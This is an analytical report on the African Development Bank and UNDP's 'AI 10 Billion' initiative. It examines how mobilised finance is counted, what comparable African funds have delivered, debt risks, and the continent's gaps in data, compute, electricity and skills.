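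A few weeks later the Bank approved €7.5 million for Breega Africa Seed I, which invests in even younger companies across the continent. Launch Base Africa's *Breega Nets $8.5m From AfDB as Development Bank Ramps Up VC Appetite* breaks this down into €5 million of equity and €2.5 million of first-loss cover, again for the Commission. The fund has a ceiling of $75 million.

The cover in both funds is much thinner than the proposed 20%. It is about 4% of Breega and 4% of Saviu II if Saviu II raises €50 million, or just under 7% of Saviu II if it raises €30 million. Suppose Saviu II raises €50 million and returns only €45 million. On the simplest terms, the tranche would absorb €2 million of the shortfall, and the other investors would lose €3 million instead of €4.8 million. That would help, but it would hardly persuade an otherwise unwilling pension fund to invest.

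Boost Africa has provided more first-loss cover before. The EIB (2022) announced a €10 million first-loss investment in a single fund, Janngo Capital, on top of an earlier €15 million. The €10 million is more than twice the first-loss money in Saviu II and Breega combined.

The two investments together come to about $16 million, or 1.6% of $1 billion. To reach $1 billion a year, the Bank would have to approve around 124 investments of this size annually. Counting all the money in both funds, at their maximum size, gives about $133 million, which the managers will invest over several years. Venture capital can therefore be only a small part of the $1 billion. Most of it would have to come as loans and infrastructure investment, where a single deal can be worth more than both funds together.

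Slow fundraising is also a problem. Saviu II reached its first close in 2023, at €12 million, and was still raising money three years later. Returns are uncertain, since some of the Bank's earlier stakes in African funds have gained value and others have fallen sharply.

### How development banks count private money

Development banks already have detailed rules for saying how much money they have brought in. The main set covers multilateral development banks, the DFIs that many governments own together, such as the AfDB and the World Bank, along with Europe's national DFIs. The Multilateral Development Banks' *MDB Methodology for Private Investment Mobilization* (2018) sorts the money in a project into the bank's own commitment, public money from others, and private money. Only private money counts as mobilised, and the guide divides it in two:

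- **Direct mobilisation** is private finance that a bank played an "active and direct" part in securing. The bank needs evidence, such as a letter appointing it to arrange the loan or a fee for doing so.
- **Indirect mobilisation** is the rest of the private money in the same project, including what the company behind the project invests itself.

The case for counting indirect money is that a development bank's presence reassures other investors, but the banks acknowledge that the causal link is weaker than for direct money. Their joint report, the MDB Task Force on Mobilization's *Mobilization of Private Finance 2024* (2026), calls this reassurance a "halo-effect" and warns readers to keep direct and indirect money separate. Under these rules, the AfDB mobilised about $4.3 billion in low- and middle-income countries in 2024 across all sectors, so another $1 billion a year for AI would be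 a large increase.

When several banks finance one project, each reports the private money it secured itself. They divide the indirect money in proportion to their commitments, so they don't all claim the same dollar.

Under these rules, a $12 million loan from the Bank to a government for a farm advice line would count as mobilising nothing, because it involves no private money, while a commercial data centre could count for tens of millions of dollars. If the partners measured AI 10 Billion only by the joint rules, they would have a reason to prefer data centres to clinics, even though farmers and health workers are among their main examples of who should benefit.

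When a bank is an ordinary investor in a fund, it can count other private investors' money only if they commit at the same close, and then normally as indirect mobilisation. The Saviu II fund had raised €25 million before the Bank's approval in 2026. Even if the fund reaches €50 million, the Bank could count at most €18.5 million, minus any part of that from public investors.

The platform itself might do better, because the joint rules let a development bank that advises a client on raising money for a specific project count the resulting private finance as direct mobilisation. But UNDP does not report under these rules, so private money it secured alone would not appear in any institution's total.

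The rules also give little indication of how long the money will stay. In *Africa's $10 billion AI bet* (2026), Mdlokovana, an analyst at the consultancy BRICS+ Consulting Group, asks whether the $10 billion will be long-term capital or short-cycle funding that disappears when political interest fades. The joint rules class any finance of a year or more as long-term. An 18-month loan to a startup would qualify, though a loan that short would do little for a data centre that takes two years to build.

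Other institutions count differently. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps the main statistics on aid, divides the credit for private money among all the public bodies in a deal. Its method covered five instruments in 2018, and the OECD (2025) has since extended its guidance to others, including simple co-financing and project finance. The UK government's *International Climate Finance KPI 12 methodology* sets a stricter test for UK climate spending by excluding finance that would have come anyway. This is closest to what most people would understand by "raising" money, but it is the hardest to measure because nobody can observe what investors would have done without the public money.

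The methods can differ widely on guarantees. If a development bank guarantees 70% of a $10 million commercial loan against default, the joint rules credit the bank with $3 million of direct mobilisation and treat the other $7 million as its own commitment, while the OECD credits it with mobilising the full $10 million.

The development banks have also been rewriting their joint rules and planned to publish a new version in 2026, so the partners would need to state which version they use.

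### One data centre, seven totals

Suppose a private company builds a data centre for $100 million. The AfDB lends $30 million and leads a lending group in which a commercial bank supplies $25 million and a European DFI $20 million. The company invests $15 million of its own, and the government pays $10 million to connect the site to the grid.

The AfDB secured the commercial bank's $25 million, so it counts that amount as direct mobilisation. The company's $15 million is indirect mobilisation, which the two DFIs divide in proportion to their lending. The AfDB supplied 60% of that lending, so it claims $9 million, and the European DFI claims the remaining $6 million.

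The OECD method credits half of the commercial loan to the AfDB as the arranger. It splits the other half between the two DFIs in proportion to their lending, which gives the AfDB another $7.5 million.

To apply the stricter British test, suppose the company had a fallback plan to build a smaller centre with $15 million of its own money and $10 million from the commercial bank. Then only the remaining $15 million of private money came because of the public lenders.

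| What someone might report | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private money the project would otherwise have lacked | $15 million |
| The OECD method's credit to the AfDB for the commercial loan | $20 million |
| The AfDB's direct mobilisation | $25 million |
| The AfDB's own loan | $30 million |
| The AfDB's direct and indirect mobilisation | $34 million |
| Money from everyone except the AfDB | $70 million |
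| The whole project | $100 million |

Every figure in the table is defensible, as long as its publisher explains what it means. But to reach $1 billion a year, the partners would need ten such data centres if they counted whole projects, about 29 if they counted the AfDB's private mobilisation under the joint rules, and 67 if they counted only private money that wouldn't have come otherwise.

The most useful report on AI 10 Billion would probably list projects with each funder's contribution shown separately, so that readers could work out whichever total they preferred. It would also help to separate signed commitments from money paid out, because a borrower can sign a loan in one year and receive most of the money three years later or not at all.

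### Five countries or twenty

An equal split of $1 billion a year would give the first five countries $200 million each. Unless the total grows, the average share would fall to $50 million as the programme expands to twenty countries.

Fifty million dollars would pay for half of the data centre above, or for four of the $12 million farm advice lines. In a country of 25 million people, it is $2 a person. A well-chosen project can do a lot with that, but it won't bring all of the report's enablers up to standard together. With $200 million a year, a government could at least attempt several of them at once. The partners will therefore have to concentrate the money in fewer countries or accept that many of the twenty will get an analysis and one or two projects.

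An equal split is unlikely because private investors go where they expect a return. Mdlokovana notes that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt received over 83% of AI startup funding in the first quarter of 2025. If the whole $1 billion followed that pattern and those four were among the twenty, they would share about $830 million and the other sixteen would average under $11 million each. This is an extreme case, because three months of startup deals are a poor guide to lending for power or public services. Still, it suggests that the partners would have to direct public and charitable money to the smaller markets for all twenty countries to benefit.

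Some of the money would also go to preparing projects. Preparation usually costs 5 to 10% of the investment, so preparing $1 billion of projects each year would cost $50 million to $100 million.

### Would loans for AI add too much to public debt?

Many of the governments that most need help can least afford to borrow. The Bank named "rising debt" among the pressures on African countries in its account of September's UN General Assembly, *At Unga81 African Development Bank Group Builds Partnerships* (allAfrica, 2026). A government that borrows for AI has to repay the loan even if the software is out of date within three years. It usually repays in dollars or euros but collects taxes in its own currency. If that currency loses a quarter of its value against the dollar, dollar repayments become a third more expensive.

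One reply is that much of the $1 billion need not be public debt. Government debt does not rise when a startup sells shares or a private data centre borrows commercially. At the General Assembly the Bank promoted guarantees, equity and blended finance to pay for infrastructure and industry. It has put $125 million into African Trade and Investment Development Insurance, which insures investors and lenders, and is helping to develop a Pan-African Guarantee Platform. The aim is for the insurer to reach $20 billion of guarantees a year. allAfrica does not mention AI among the uses, but a lender to a data centre might well want this kind of cover.

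This reply works for projects that can earn money from customers. It doesn't help much with primary clinics or digital identity, which governments mostly pay for themselves. Private deals can also create obligations for governments. If a government promises to buy a data centre's services for fifteen years, or to reimburse a guarantor, that promise may not appear in its debt figures until something goes wrong.

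The other reply is that AI will raise output, and that governments can repay from the extra taxes. Suppose a government borrows $50 million over 20 years at 5%, and repays about $4 million a year. If it collects 16% of national income in tax, roughly the African average, the investment must add about $25 million to the economy, half the value of the loan, in each of the 20 years for the extra tax to cover the repayments. On the easier terms used earlier, 1% over 30 years, the figure falls to about $12 million a year.

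Some projects might manage that. An advice line that raised the incomes of 500,000 farmers by $50 a year each would add $25 million. But smallholders pay little tax, so the government would collect only a small part of the gain and could be left short of cash even if the project was well worth its cost to the country.

The debt objection is strongest for large public infrastructure that a government finances on ordinary terms, especially if the country already struggles to repay its debts. It is weaker for small services financed with cheap loans. The hypothetical advice line would cost $1.5 million a year to run, plus about $465,000 a year to repay a loan on easy terms. Even if a grant replaced the loan, the ministry would still have to pay about three-quarters of the annual cost.

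## What similar funds and pledges have delivered

The AfDB has helped start several large fundraising efforts over the past decade, and other organizations have announced funds for AI. Their records give a rough idea of how much of the $10 billion might arrive, and how soon.

### The Alliance for Green Infrastructure in Africa

The closest precedent is the Alliance for Green Infrastructure in Africa (AGIA), which gets projects ready for investors, such as solar plants and electric buses. The AfDB announced it in February 2022 with the African Union and Africa50, an infrastructure investor owned mainly by African governments. AGIA also has a $10 billion headline figure. Solomon Quaynor, who leads AI 10 Billion for the AfDB, also speaks for it on AGIA.

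The partners in the Alliance for Green Infrastructure in Africa (AGIA) planned to raise up to $500 million to prepare early-stage projects, which they expected to generate up to $10 billion in "investment opportunities" (African Development Bank, 2022). That ratio of $20 of investment per dollar of preparation is reasonable if preparation costs 5% of a project and investors fund every project, but some projects always fail at the feasibility stage. In a May 2024 note for G7 finance ministers, the partners called AGIA a "$10 billion execution-led initiative", although they were still trying to raise the $500 million.

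The formal launch came in November 2022 at COP27, the UN climate conference in Egypt. According to the African Development Bank's *COP27* (2022), the alliance would prepare projects, rate how green they were, reduce the risk for co-financiers and attract institutional investors such as pension funds. It would cover energy, transport, water, health infrastructure and broadband. The G7's *Alliance for Green Infrastructure in Africa* (2024) sets out a simpler structure:

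- a $100 million facility that gives grants for technical assistance and better regulation
- a $400 million project development fund, managed by Africa50, that invests in projects before they are ready for ordinary lenders
- a framework for finding $10 billion to build the projects without adding to government debt

Donors pledged more than $175 million at the next climate conference, COP28, in December 2023. The table compares the pledges listed in ReliefWeb's *COP28* with the investors that Africa50 named when the project development fund reached its first close.

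| Donor | Pledge at COP28 | Named at the first close? |
|---|---|---|
| AfDB | Up to $40 million | Yes, with $40 million |
| Arab Bank for Economic Development in Africa | $40 million | No |
| Germany | Up to €26 million | Yes, with €26 million |
| France | €20 million | No |
| Japan | $10 million | No |
| West African Development Bank | No amount given | Yes |
| Three Cairns Group, a philanthropic investor | No amount given | Yes, through the African Climate Foundation |

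The missing donors may have given to the grant facility instead, or Africa50 may have left them off its list, so they did not necessarily break their promises. Britain and the Soros Economic Development Fund joined after COP28.

Africa50 announced in *Alliance for Green Infrastructure in Africa’s Project Development Fund (AGIA-PD)* (2025) that the fund reached its first close on 13 August 2025, at $118 million. The AfDB contributed $40 million, about a third of the total. According to Business Front, $20 million of this was grants, $10 million was commercial equity and $10 million was junior (first-loss) equity. The six investors that Africa50 named were all development banks, a government department or philanthropies, so the fund began with almost no money from the commercial investors it was designed to attract.

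The fund reached its first close 33 months after the COP27 launch and about 42 months after the original announcement. The partners also lowered their expectations. In December 2023 they were working towards a first close of $500 million, but by May 2024 they hoped for $250 million to $300 million that September. The first close raised $118 million. The earlier figures covered the grant facility as well as the fund, so they are not quite comparable with that amount, but the fund alone had still raised only 30% of its $400 million target.

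In August 2026 Africa50 (2026) announced another $50 million for early-stage, climate-resilient projects. The investors were Italy's Cassa Depositi e Prestiti and France's Proparco, according to AVCA's *Africa50 secures US$50mn from Cassa Depositi e Prestiti and Proparco* (2026). The money is probably for the AGIA fund, since the purpose matches and Proparco had signed up at COP28. If so, the fund has $168 million, or 42% of its target, four and a half years after the first announcement. Africa50 does not appear to have published how much the fund has spent.

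If AI 10 Billion took as long as AGIA did from launch to first close, its first pooled commitments would arrive in November 2028. That is 25 months after the partners promised $1 billion a year in October 2026, so about $2 billion would already be due. The initiative could move faster, because the AfDB can lend to AI projects from its own resources without waiting for a fund. Money for early-stage project development is also harder to raise than loans for finished projects, since much of it pays for studies of projects that are never built.

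### The $60 billion Africa AI Fund

African governments announced a far larger AI fund, of $60 billion, at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in April 2025. It would combine public, private and philanthropic capital, according to ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund*. Fifty-two countries signed the accompanying declaration.

Nine months later the fund was still "largely on paper", according to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). The signatories had not agreed how much each would pay, what share would come from development banks and private investors, or when fundraising would start. They planned an Africa AI Council to oversee the fund and expected to name its members before the summit, then scheduled for July 2025. By mid-January 2026 the council's structure and authority were still unclear.

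A Moroccan official was somewhat reassured that the fund had at least been costed. No government, bank or foundation appears to have committed money to it since.

### Adesina's $10 billion proposal

Akinwumi Adesina proposed the Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund only a month ago. Whitehead describes it as the anchor of a wider $50 billion effort, which implies $4 from elsewhere for every dollar in the fund. Few details seem to be public, and no investor appears to have joined.

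Adesina knows the difficulties better than most people who propose funds. He was president of the AfDB when it launched AGIA, and he chaired Africa50 in its early years. But he can no longer draw on a development bank's balance sheet, so he would have to persuade someone else to make the first commitment.

### Would these funds compete with AI 10 Billion?

The three efforts would compete during fundraising, because all need donors to accept the riskiest part of the investment and few donors do this on a large scale. A finance ministry that receives three requests to fund African AI in one year may well choose one, or wait to see which survives.

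If either fund did raise money, though, it could help AI 10 Billion, because the AfDB and UNDP plan to prepare projects but have no fund to pay for them. Either fund would need projects to invest in, and could buy into a data centre or a farm-advice company through the AfDB and UNDP's investment platform. The partners would then have to avoid counting the same dollar towards both the $10 billion and the $60 billion.

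Smaller efforts could also fit into AI 10 Billion. The East African Community, one of the regional blocs that the Bank and UNDP hope to involve, has adopted a declaration committing its members to a Regional AI Technologies Fund. iAfrica cited the declaration and AI 10 Billion as signs that financiers were lining up "billions of dollars for the sector", but AI 10 Billion was still a plan to raise money, and no financier had publicly committed any.

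The United Arab Emirates may be a more useful partner or a more serious rival. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg, it pledged $1 billion for AI in Africa, covering education, healthcare and climate adaptation (Amonimo, 2025, *UAE Commits $1 Billion to Transform Africa’s AI Infrastructure at G20 Summit*). That equals one year of AI 10 Billion funding and comes from a single government that can afford it. But if the UAE spent the money through its own companies and agencies, the AfDB and UNDP would have little say over where it went.

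### Efforts that raised their money

The African Development Fund, the Bank Group's concessional lender, raised $11 billion from 43 partners in December 2025, 23% more than in the previous round, according to the African Development Bank's *African Development Fund mobilises a historic $11 billion* (2025). The total is more than AI 10 Billion is seeking, and the Fund raised it while aid budgets were falling.

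This shows that donors will still provide large sums for Africa, but not that they will do so for AI. They top up the Fund every three years through an established negotiation, and the Fund pays for roads, power, water and much else. If the Fund put 5% of the new money into AI-related projects, that would be about $180 million a year.

Africa50 has a more modest record. BusinessDay reported that the fund, which held its founding assembly in July 2015, had commitments of $830 million at its first annual meeting and hoped to reach $1 billion within six to nine months. By September 2024 it had raised just over $1.1 billion and "catalysed" another $4.4 billion, according to *‘Infrastructure is not only about projects, it’s about improving lives’* (Appiah, 2024), an article that Africa50 sponsored. Africa50's *Annual Report 2025* puts the total value of its 34 projects at more than $9 billion,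 which includes other funders' money.

Africa50 has also attracted African institutional investors, which AGIA's first close did not clearly do. Africa50's separate Infrastructure Acceleration Fund raised $275 million from more than 20 of them, including pension funds and insurers, according to TechAfrica News. These investors might buy into a data centre with reliable customers, but they are much less likely to want a stake in a clinic's software.

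The Africa Enterprise Challenge Fund (AECF) has backed small companies for nearly two decades. AECF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the fund's spending at about $290 million across 698 enterprises, and the private investment this attracted at more than $942 million. The total, about $1.23 billion, is only slightly more than AI 10 Billion hopes to mobilize every year.

| Effort | Announced or founded | Sum sought | Committed | Spent | Source |
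|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIA | February 2022 | $500 million | $118 million to its fund by August 2025, probably $168 million now | Unclear | Africa50 |
| Africa AI Fund | April 2025 | $60 billion | None reported | None reported | News Ghana |
| Adesina's AI fund | November 2026 | $10 billion | None reported | None reported | Whitehead |
| UAE's AI for Development | November 2025 | $1 billion | $1 billion pledged | Unclear | Amonimo |
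| African Development Fund, latest round | December 2025 | Unclear | $11 billion | Unclear | African Development Bank |
| Africa50 | July 2015 | $1 billion (early target) | Over $1.1 billion by September 2024 | Unclear | Appiah |
| AECF | Nearly two decades ago | No single target | Unclear | About $290 million | AECF |

The "spent" column is the least satisfactory. Institutions publicise the money they raise much more readily than the money they pay out, and of these seven only AECF gives a clear total of what it has spent.

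### How much private money follows a public dollar

Development banks and European DFIs mobilised $20.8 billion of private money in Africa in 2024, of which $11.9 billion was direct mobilisation, according to the joint report by the MDB Task Force on Mobilization. These figures exclude North Africa, which the report groups with the Middle East. Adding up the institutions' own figures gives a total of $21.9 billion, because the report classifies some deals differently from table to table.

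The OECD (2026) uses a different counting method and finds a similar average for Africa, $19.7 billion a year between 2021 and 2024. Africa received more than any other region, but the money tended to go to countries that investors consider safer. Only 8% of the worldwide total reached low-income countries.

Flows to those countries are also volatile. Development banks mobilised a record $10.2 billion for them in 2023 (IFC, 2025), but only $6.6 billion in 2024, a fall of more than a third. Nearly all of this was in Africa. A single large power or mining deal can change the total a lot, so one bad year doesn't establish a trend. But a programme that promises the same amount every year in twenty countries, some of them very poor, has to expect years like 2024.

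By its own figures, the AfDB mobilised $4.3 billion in 2024, of which $835 million went to low-income countries. Nearly $1.4 billion was for infrastructure of all kinds, but the Bank mobilised only $101 million of that directly, through its own deal-making. To bring in $1 billion a year this way for the initiative's data centres and power supplies, it would have to mobilise roughly ten times as much as it did directly for all infrastructure in 2024.

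Development banks also find it hard to attract private money to the sectors that UNDP uses as examples. Across all low- and middle-income countries, agriculture received 1.8% of the private money the banks mobilised and health received 1.2%. Banking and business services received 39%, which suggests better prospects for credit tools.

The joint report has no lending totals, so it can't show how many private dollars follow each public one. The best-known estimate comes from Attridge and Engen, who calculated for the think tank ODI in 2019 that each dollar from development banks and DFIs brought in $0.75 of private finance in developing countries, and only $0.37 in low-income ones. At those ratios, the public share of a $1 billion year would be:

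| | Public money | Private money |
|---|---|---|
| At the average ratio ($0.75) | $571 million | $429 million |
| At the low-income ratio ($0.37) | $730 million | $270 million |

If the partners meant $1 billion of private money alone, public lenders would need to supply another $1.3 billion at the average ratio, or $2.7 billion at the lower ratio.

Africa50's figures imply a ratio of 4 to 1 and AECF's just over 3 to 1. Both are much better than the ODI ratios, but each institution used its own definition. Challenge funds like AECF also usually require companies to invest alongside them, so some of that money would probably have gone into the business anyway. The ODI ratios are a safer guide for a programme that includes public services, though they are seven years old and cover few technology projects.

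### One billion dollars beside current investment

African startups raised more than $200 million in AI-related funding over two years, according to News Ghana. That is about $100 million a year, close to the average implied by the Bank's count since 2021. AI 10 Billion would be ten times the size of the existing market if it put all its money into AI startups. Investors could not put that much into these startups without backing many weak companies.

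The initiative looks less unrealistic when compared with technology investment as a whole. African technology startups raised about $3.2 billion in equity and debt in 2024, a slow year, according to the investment firm Partech. Cloud companies have also pledged large sums for data centres. Amazon Web Services said in 2023 that it would invest about R30 billion, roughly $1.7 billion at the time, in its South African cloud facilities by 2029. Microsoft promised another R5.4 billion, about $300 million, in March 2025.

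| Annual flow or need in Africa | Size | $1 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| AI startup funding | About $100 million | Ten times as much |
| All technology startup funding, 2024 | $3.2 billion | 31% |
| Private money mobilised by development banks, 2024 | $20.8 billion | 5% |
| Infrastructure needs, as the AfDB estimated them in 2022 | $130–170 billion | Under 1% |

A total of $1 billion a year is plausible for AI and the electricity and networks it uses, but very ambitious for AI alone. Private companies may already be spending a good part of that amount on data centres in South Africa. Getting money to places that companies would otherwise ignore is harder.

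In November 2026 the AfDB warned that Africa was getting only limited benefits from global investment in AI and computing (Whitehead, 2026, *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*).

### Why some efforts raised their money

The African Development Fund raised $11 billion in a single round, while AGIA struggled to reach $118 million, so size does not explain why some funds raised more easily than others. The African Development Fund already had a legal entity, a staff and a list of governments that expected to be asked for contributions. Africa50 had shareholders who subscribed for stakes, and the UAE's pledge had one named payer. The Africa AI Fund had 52 signatories, but none had agreed to pay a particular share.

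AGIA falls in between. It had an experienced manager and a willing anchor investor, but had to create a new fund and negotiate separately with each donor. Its early pledges also depended on later approvals, including one from the AfDB's board.

On this evidence, AI 10 Billion has better prospects than the Africa AI Fund because a working bank backs it. But it still lacks a stated amount from the AfDB, which is what got AGIA to a first close. If the AfDB's board approved even $100 million for the initiative, other funders would have a definite amount to match.

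Seven efforts are too few to prove any of this, and they aren't a fair sample. Successful funds keep publishing annual reports, while failed ones tend to disappear without an announcement, so the list probably makes fundraising look easier than it is. The AfDB was also closely involved in three of the seven, so their results partly reflect the Bank's reputation rather than the merits of their design. None of the efforts with a long record was about AI, and enthusiasm for AI could make donors commit or withdraw sooner.

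It is also too early to conclude that the newer funds have failed. The Africa AI Fund is 20 months old. AGIA had $216 million in pledges but had not reached a first close 20 months after its launch at COP27.

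## Electricity, computing power, data and skills

Most of the money the partners raise is meant for the four enablers other than capital. The Bank's 2025 report scored Africa on all five enablers, and the scores give the initiative a rough baseline.

### The readiness index

The index averages a country's five scores, each out of 100. Africa as a whole scores 32, which the African Development Bank compares with 68 for 18 G20 economies (presumably all the member countries except South Africa) and 46 for the rest of the world. These G20 economies lead Africa by 32 points on skills and 42 on trust.

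Equal weighting looks arbitrary, since nobody knows whether a point of trust is worth as much as a point of computing power. The last column of the table shows Africa's total if one enabler counts double.

| Enabler | Africa's score | Total if this enabler counts double |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 45 | 34.2 |
| Compute | 22 | 30.3 |
| Skills | 29 | 31.5 |
| Trust | 36 | 32.7 |
| Capital | 28 | 31.3 |

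Changing the weights barely affects Africa's total. AFD weights its own index very unequally, giving almost 31% to the number of published articles and under 4% to telecommunications infrastructure. Even if the Bank cut the weight of compute to the one AFD gives telecommunications and divided the rest equally, Africa's total would rise only to 34.

Averaging the scores is harder to defend, because it lets a country make up for having no compute with excellent data, which shouldn't be possible if the enablers must improve together. A country with 80 for data, 40 each for skills and trust, and zero for compute and capital would also score 32. Multiplying the scores and taking the fifth root would give that country zero but leave Africa almost unchanged at 31. The choice of method therefore has little effect on Africa's overall score but a large effect on country rankings, which the partners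 would rely on if they used the index to help choose where to start.

The continental figure also hides large differences. If ten countries scored 50, the other 44 would average only 28.

A more basic doubt is whether countries become ready for AI before people start using it. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 national assessments to examine what readiness means in countries where people have already adopted AI. According to UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend*, about 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. A clerk can use it on a smartphone without a national data centre.

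### Data and languages

A voice service for farmers needs recordings of people speaking, text in their language, and facts about local prices, pests and soils. The Bank wanted the African Union and the regional blocs to adopt common rules by December 2026 for "FAIR" data, which others can find, access, combine and reuse. It named Ghana's health datasets and Rwanda's agriculture portals as early examples.

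It also asked universities to publish, as a stretch target, an open collection of 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in several languages. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, or 3,000 times as many. If split evenly among 50 languages, the collection would provide 100 million tokens for each, enough to help adapt an existing model but far too little to build a good one from scratch. The report's goal for 2035 is for African material to make up 10% of the world's training tokens. In a training set the size of Llama 3's, that would be 1.5 trillion tokens, or 300 such collections.

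Africa's best score is for data, but that score is probably a poor guide to how much data exists in African languages. A country can publish good crop statistics and still have few recordings of the languages its farmers speak. In *AI for Development*, Opp, UNDP's chief digital officer, writes that many models are unavailable or perform poorly for the 1.2 billion native speakers of "low-resource" languages, those with little digital text or speech. The Local Language Accelerator is part of UNDP's response.

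Language data is one of the better uses for the initiative's money. Recordings keep most of their value for decades, while AI chips lose most of theirs in a few years. Foreign companies also have less reason to collect data in a language whose speakers can't pay much.

### Computing power

Developers need compute twice, first to train or adapt a model and then to run it each time someone asks a question. The Bank's report asked for the following by December 2026:

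- The African Union and regional blocs would start building two data embassies equipped with GPUs, and begin a pilot of shared computing vouchers.
- Private companies would fill the voucher pool, with a stretch target of about 50 million GPU-hours.
- Companies would also co-finance small data centres in two "edge" corridors.

The AI Hub's allocation of 1.5 million GPU-hours in Nairobi is 3% of the voucher target. It equals about 171 chips running continuously for a year. Each of the 130 innovators would get about 11,500 hours on average, the equivalent of a little more than one chip running all year.

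This computing time is useful for adapting an existing model, but it doesn't go far in building new ones. Meta used about 1.46 million GPU-hours to train the smallest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024, nearly as much as the whole Nairobi allocation. The machines are also mostly or entirely abroad. Cineca provided its part of the time on Leonardo, its supercomputer in Italy, according to UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026). Crane AI Labs, one of the startups, used Leonardo to process Luganda, a Ugandan language.

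| | GPU-hours | Chips running for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Nairobi allocation | 1.5 million | 171 |
| Unmet demand for training, over three years | 7 million | 799 |
| The Bank's stretch target for vouchers | 50 million | 5,708 |
| Cassava's planned chips, per year | 105 million | 12,000 |

The last row is based on the plans of Cassava Technologies, an African company that is partnering with the chipmaker NVIDIA to install 12,000 GPUs (World Economic Forum (2025)). Cassava is still expanding, but at full size it could supply the Bank's entire target in under six months.

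The Bank's target is about seven times the World Economic Forum's estimate of demand for computing power from researchers, startups and smaller firms. The target may still be reasonable, because the estimate covers only training, and running a popular service can use far more compute than training its model. People also don't plan projects around machines they can't get. Only 5% of African AI innovators have reliable access to advanced compute, which the Forum takes as a sign of hidden demand. Even so, given the size of the gap, vouchers to help startups pay for existing machines seem more urgent than new buildings.

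Africa has roughly 0.2% of the world's AI computing resources and 0.3% of public cloud use, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global ‘compute’ gap*. Opp puts its share of the world's data centres at 2%, while *UN urges Africa to borrow, boost revenue to fund AI infrastructure gap* (Ajayi, 2026) cites a UN Economic Commission for Africa figure of under 1%. Data centre counts are a poor measure of computing capacity because they can treat a small facility and a huge campus alike.

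The most powerful cloud equipment is not available in Africa. Google offers none of its Tensor Processing Units, chips it designed for AI, from sites there (Newzroom dot Africa's *Fastest cloud AI chips and zones are outside Africa* (2026)). Firms that want to use them must send their data abroad, which adds delay, transit fees and legal work.

### Electricity and connections

In 2024, when nearly 600 million Africans had no electricity, the World Bank and the AfDB launched Mission 300, a programme to connect 300 million of them by 2030. Many who have a connection can't rely on it. In World Bank surveys, around three-quarters of firms in sub-Saharan Africa report power cuts.

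A data centre needs uninterrupted power, so its owner pays for batteries and generators on top of the grid supply. The Bank's report proposes two separate power feeds for each GPU hub and long-term contracts with renewable suppliers. In Bologna in June 2026, Italian and African institutions also agreed to work on modular data centres that can keep running on an unstable grid.

The largest projects can overwhelm a national grid. Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, planned a $1 billion data centre in Kenya, where generation is around 3,000 megawatts and peak demand about 2,400. According to an account in allAfrica, the project would have used more than half the country's power, which is at least 1,200 megawatts, or twice what Kenya has to spare at the peak. The main obstacle, however, according to the same account, was that G42 wanted government guarantees for the full expansion,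 which would have left taxpayers carrying the risk of a private investment.

African startups need much less power. If each chip and its cooling take 1.5 kilowatts, then over a year the Nairobi allocation would need about a quarter of a megawatt and the Bank's 50 million GPU-hours would need less than 9 megawatts, either of which Kenya could supply.

Electricity prices differ widely, from a few US cents per kilowatt-hour in Ethiopia to nearly 20 cents for many businesses in Kenya, but cheap power gives a country only a small advantage in exporting compute. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a study for the World Bank, uses a trade model of 85 countries and finds that the cost of producing compute differs by only 12–20%, because hardware accounts for most of it and hardware prices are much the same everywhere. Small worries about regulation, finance or data protection are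 enough to cancel the advantage of cheap power.

Users also have problems with power and connections. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that 38% of people in its Africa region, which excludes most of North Africa, used the internet in 2024, compared with 68% worldwide. But many AI services don't require everyone to be online.

| Service | Where it can run | What has to work locally |
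|---|---|---|
| Telephone advice for farmers | Distant server | An ordinary phone and a mobile signal |
| Offline voice assistant | The phone itself | A fairly capable smartphone and a place to charge it |
| Credit scoring for traders | Distant server, overnight if necessary | Digital records of sales or payments |
| Camera checks in a factory | Small computer on site | Steady power |
| Decision support in a clinic | Tablet for simple questions, distant server for harder ones | A charged tablet and, at times, a connection |
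| Training a language model | Supercomputer or cloud abroad | A good connection for the developer |

None of these strictly needs a large data centre in the same country. Distance adds little delay, because light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200,000 kilometres a second. Sending a question over 10,000 kilometres of cable and getting the answer back adds about a tenth of a second. A caller might notice this delay in a live conversation, but it wouldn't matter to a bank scoring loans overnight.

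The World Bank calls cheap, local applications of this sort "small AI", according to African Business' *Strengthening Africa’s AI Foundations* (2025). Devices can be their main obstacle. In Bologna, the Italian firm Twist expressed interest in supplying refurbished phones, tablets and laptops for offline voice services, but it has not announced how many.

### Skills

AI services need engineers to build and maintain them, officials who can buy them sensibly, and nurses or farm advisers who can tell when an answer is wrong. The Bank's targets are mostly about engineers. It wanted universities to certify 5,000 mid-career machine-learning engineers by the end of 2026, rising to 15,000 by 2028, and to agree on one continent-wide standard for short AI qualifications. It also asked for four laboratories to teach "MLOps", the work of keeping a model running properly once people are using it.

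Five thousand engineers would average about 93 per country, which could make a difference in a small country if they stay. The report lists "talent flight" among its main risks and proposes fellowships that oblige recipients to work in their home countries afterwards. It names two existing programmes, Moringa School in Kenya and AI Fridays in Senegal.

Free training for public officials launched in September 2026. The Bank calls it the first step in carrying out the 2025 report's recommendations. Stanford University Online and SDA Bocconi, an Italian business school, developed the self-paced online courses, which cover AI fundamentals, leadership and procurement. Serving officials in the Bank's African member countries can enrol if they work on AI in public services, digital infrastructure, partnerships with companies, or innovation, according to allAfrica.

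The self-paced course for officials fills a gap. Ousmane Fall, the Bank's director for industrial and trade development, said governments had "neglected" this kind of training, and UNDP also sees a shortage of human capacity as the bottleneck in government. Because a self-paced course is easy to abandon, the number of officials who finish will be a better measure of its success than the number who enrol. Google, which sells cloud services to governments, provides the platform and content with Apolitical. Governments can still reasonably accept the free training, but they might also want independent advice before they sign a cloud contract.

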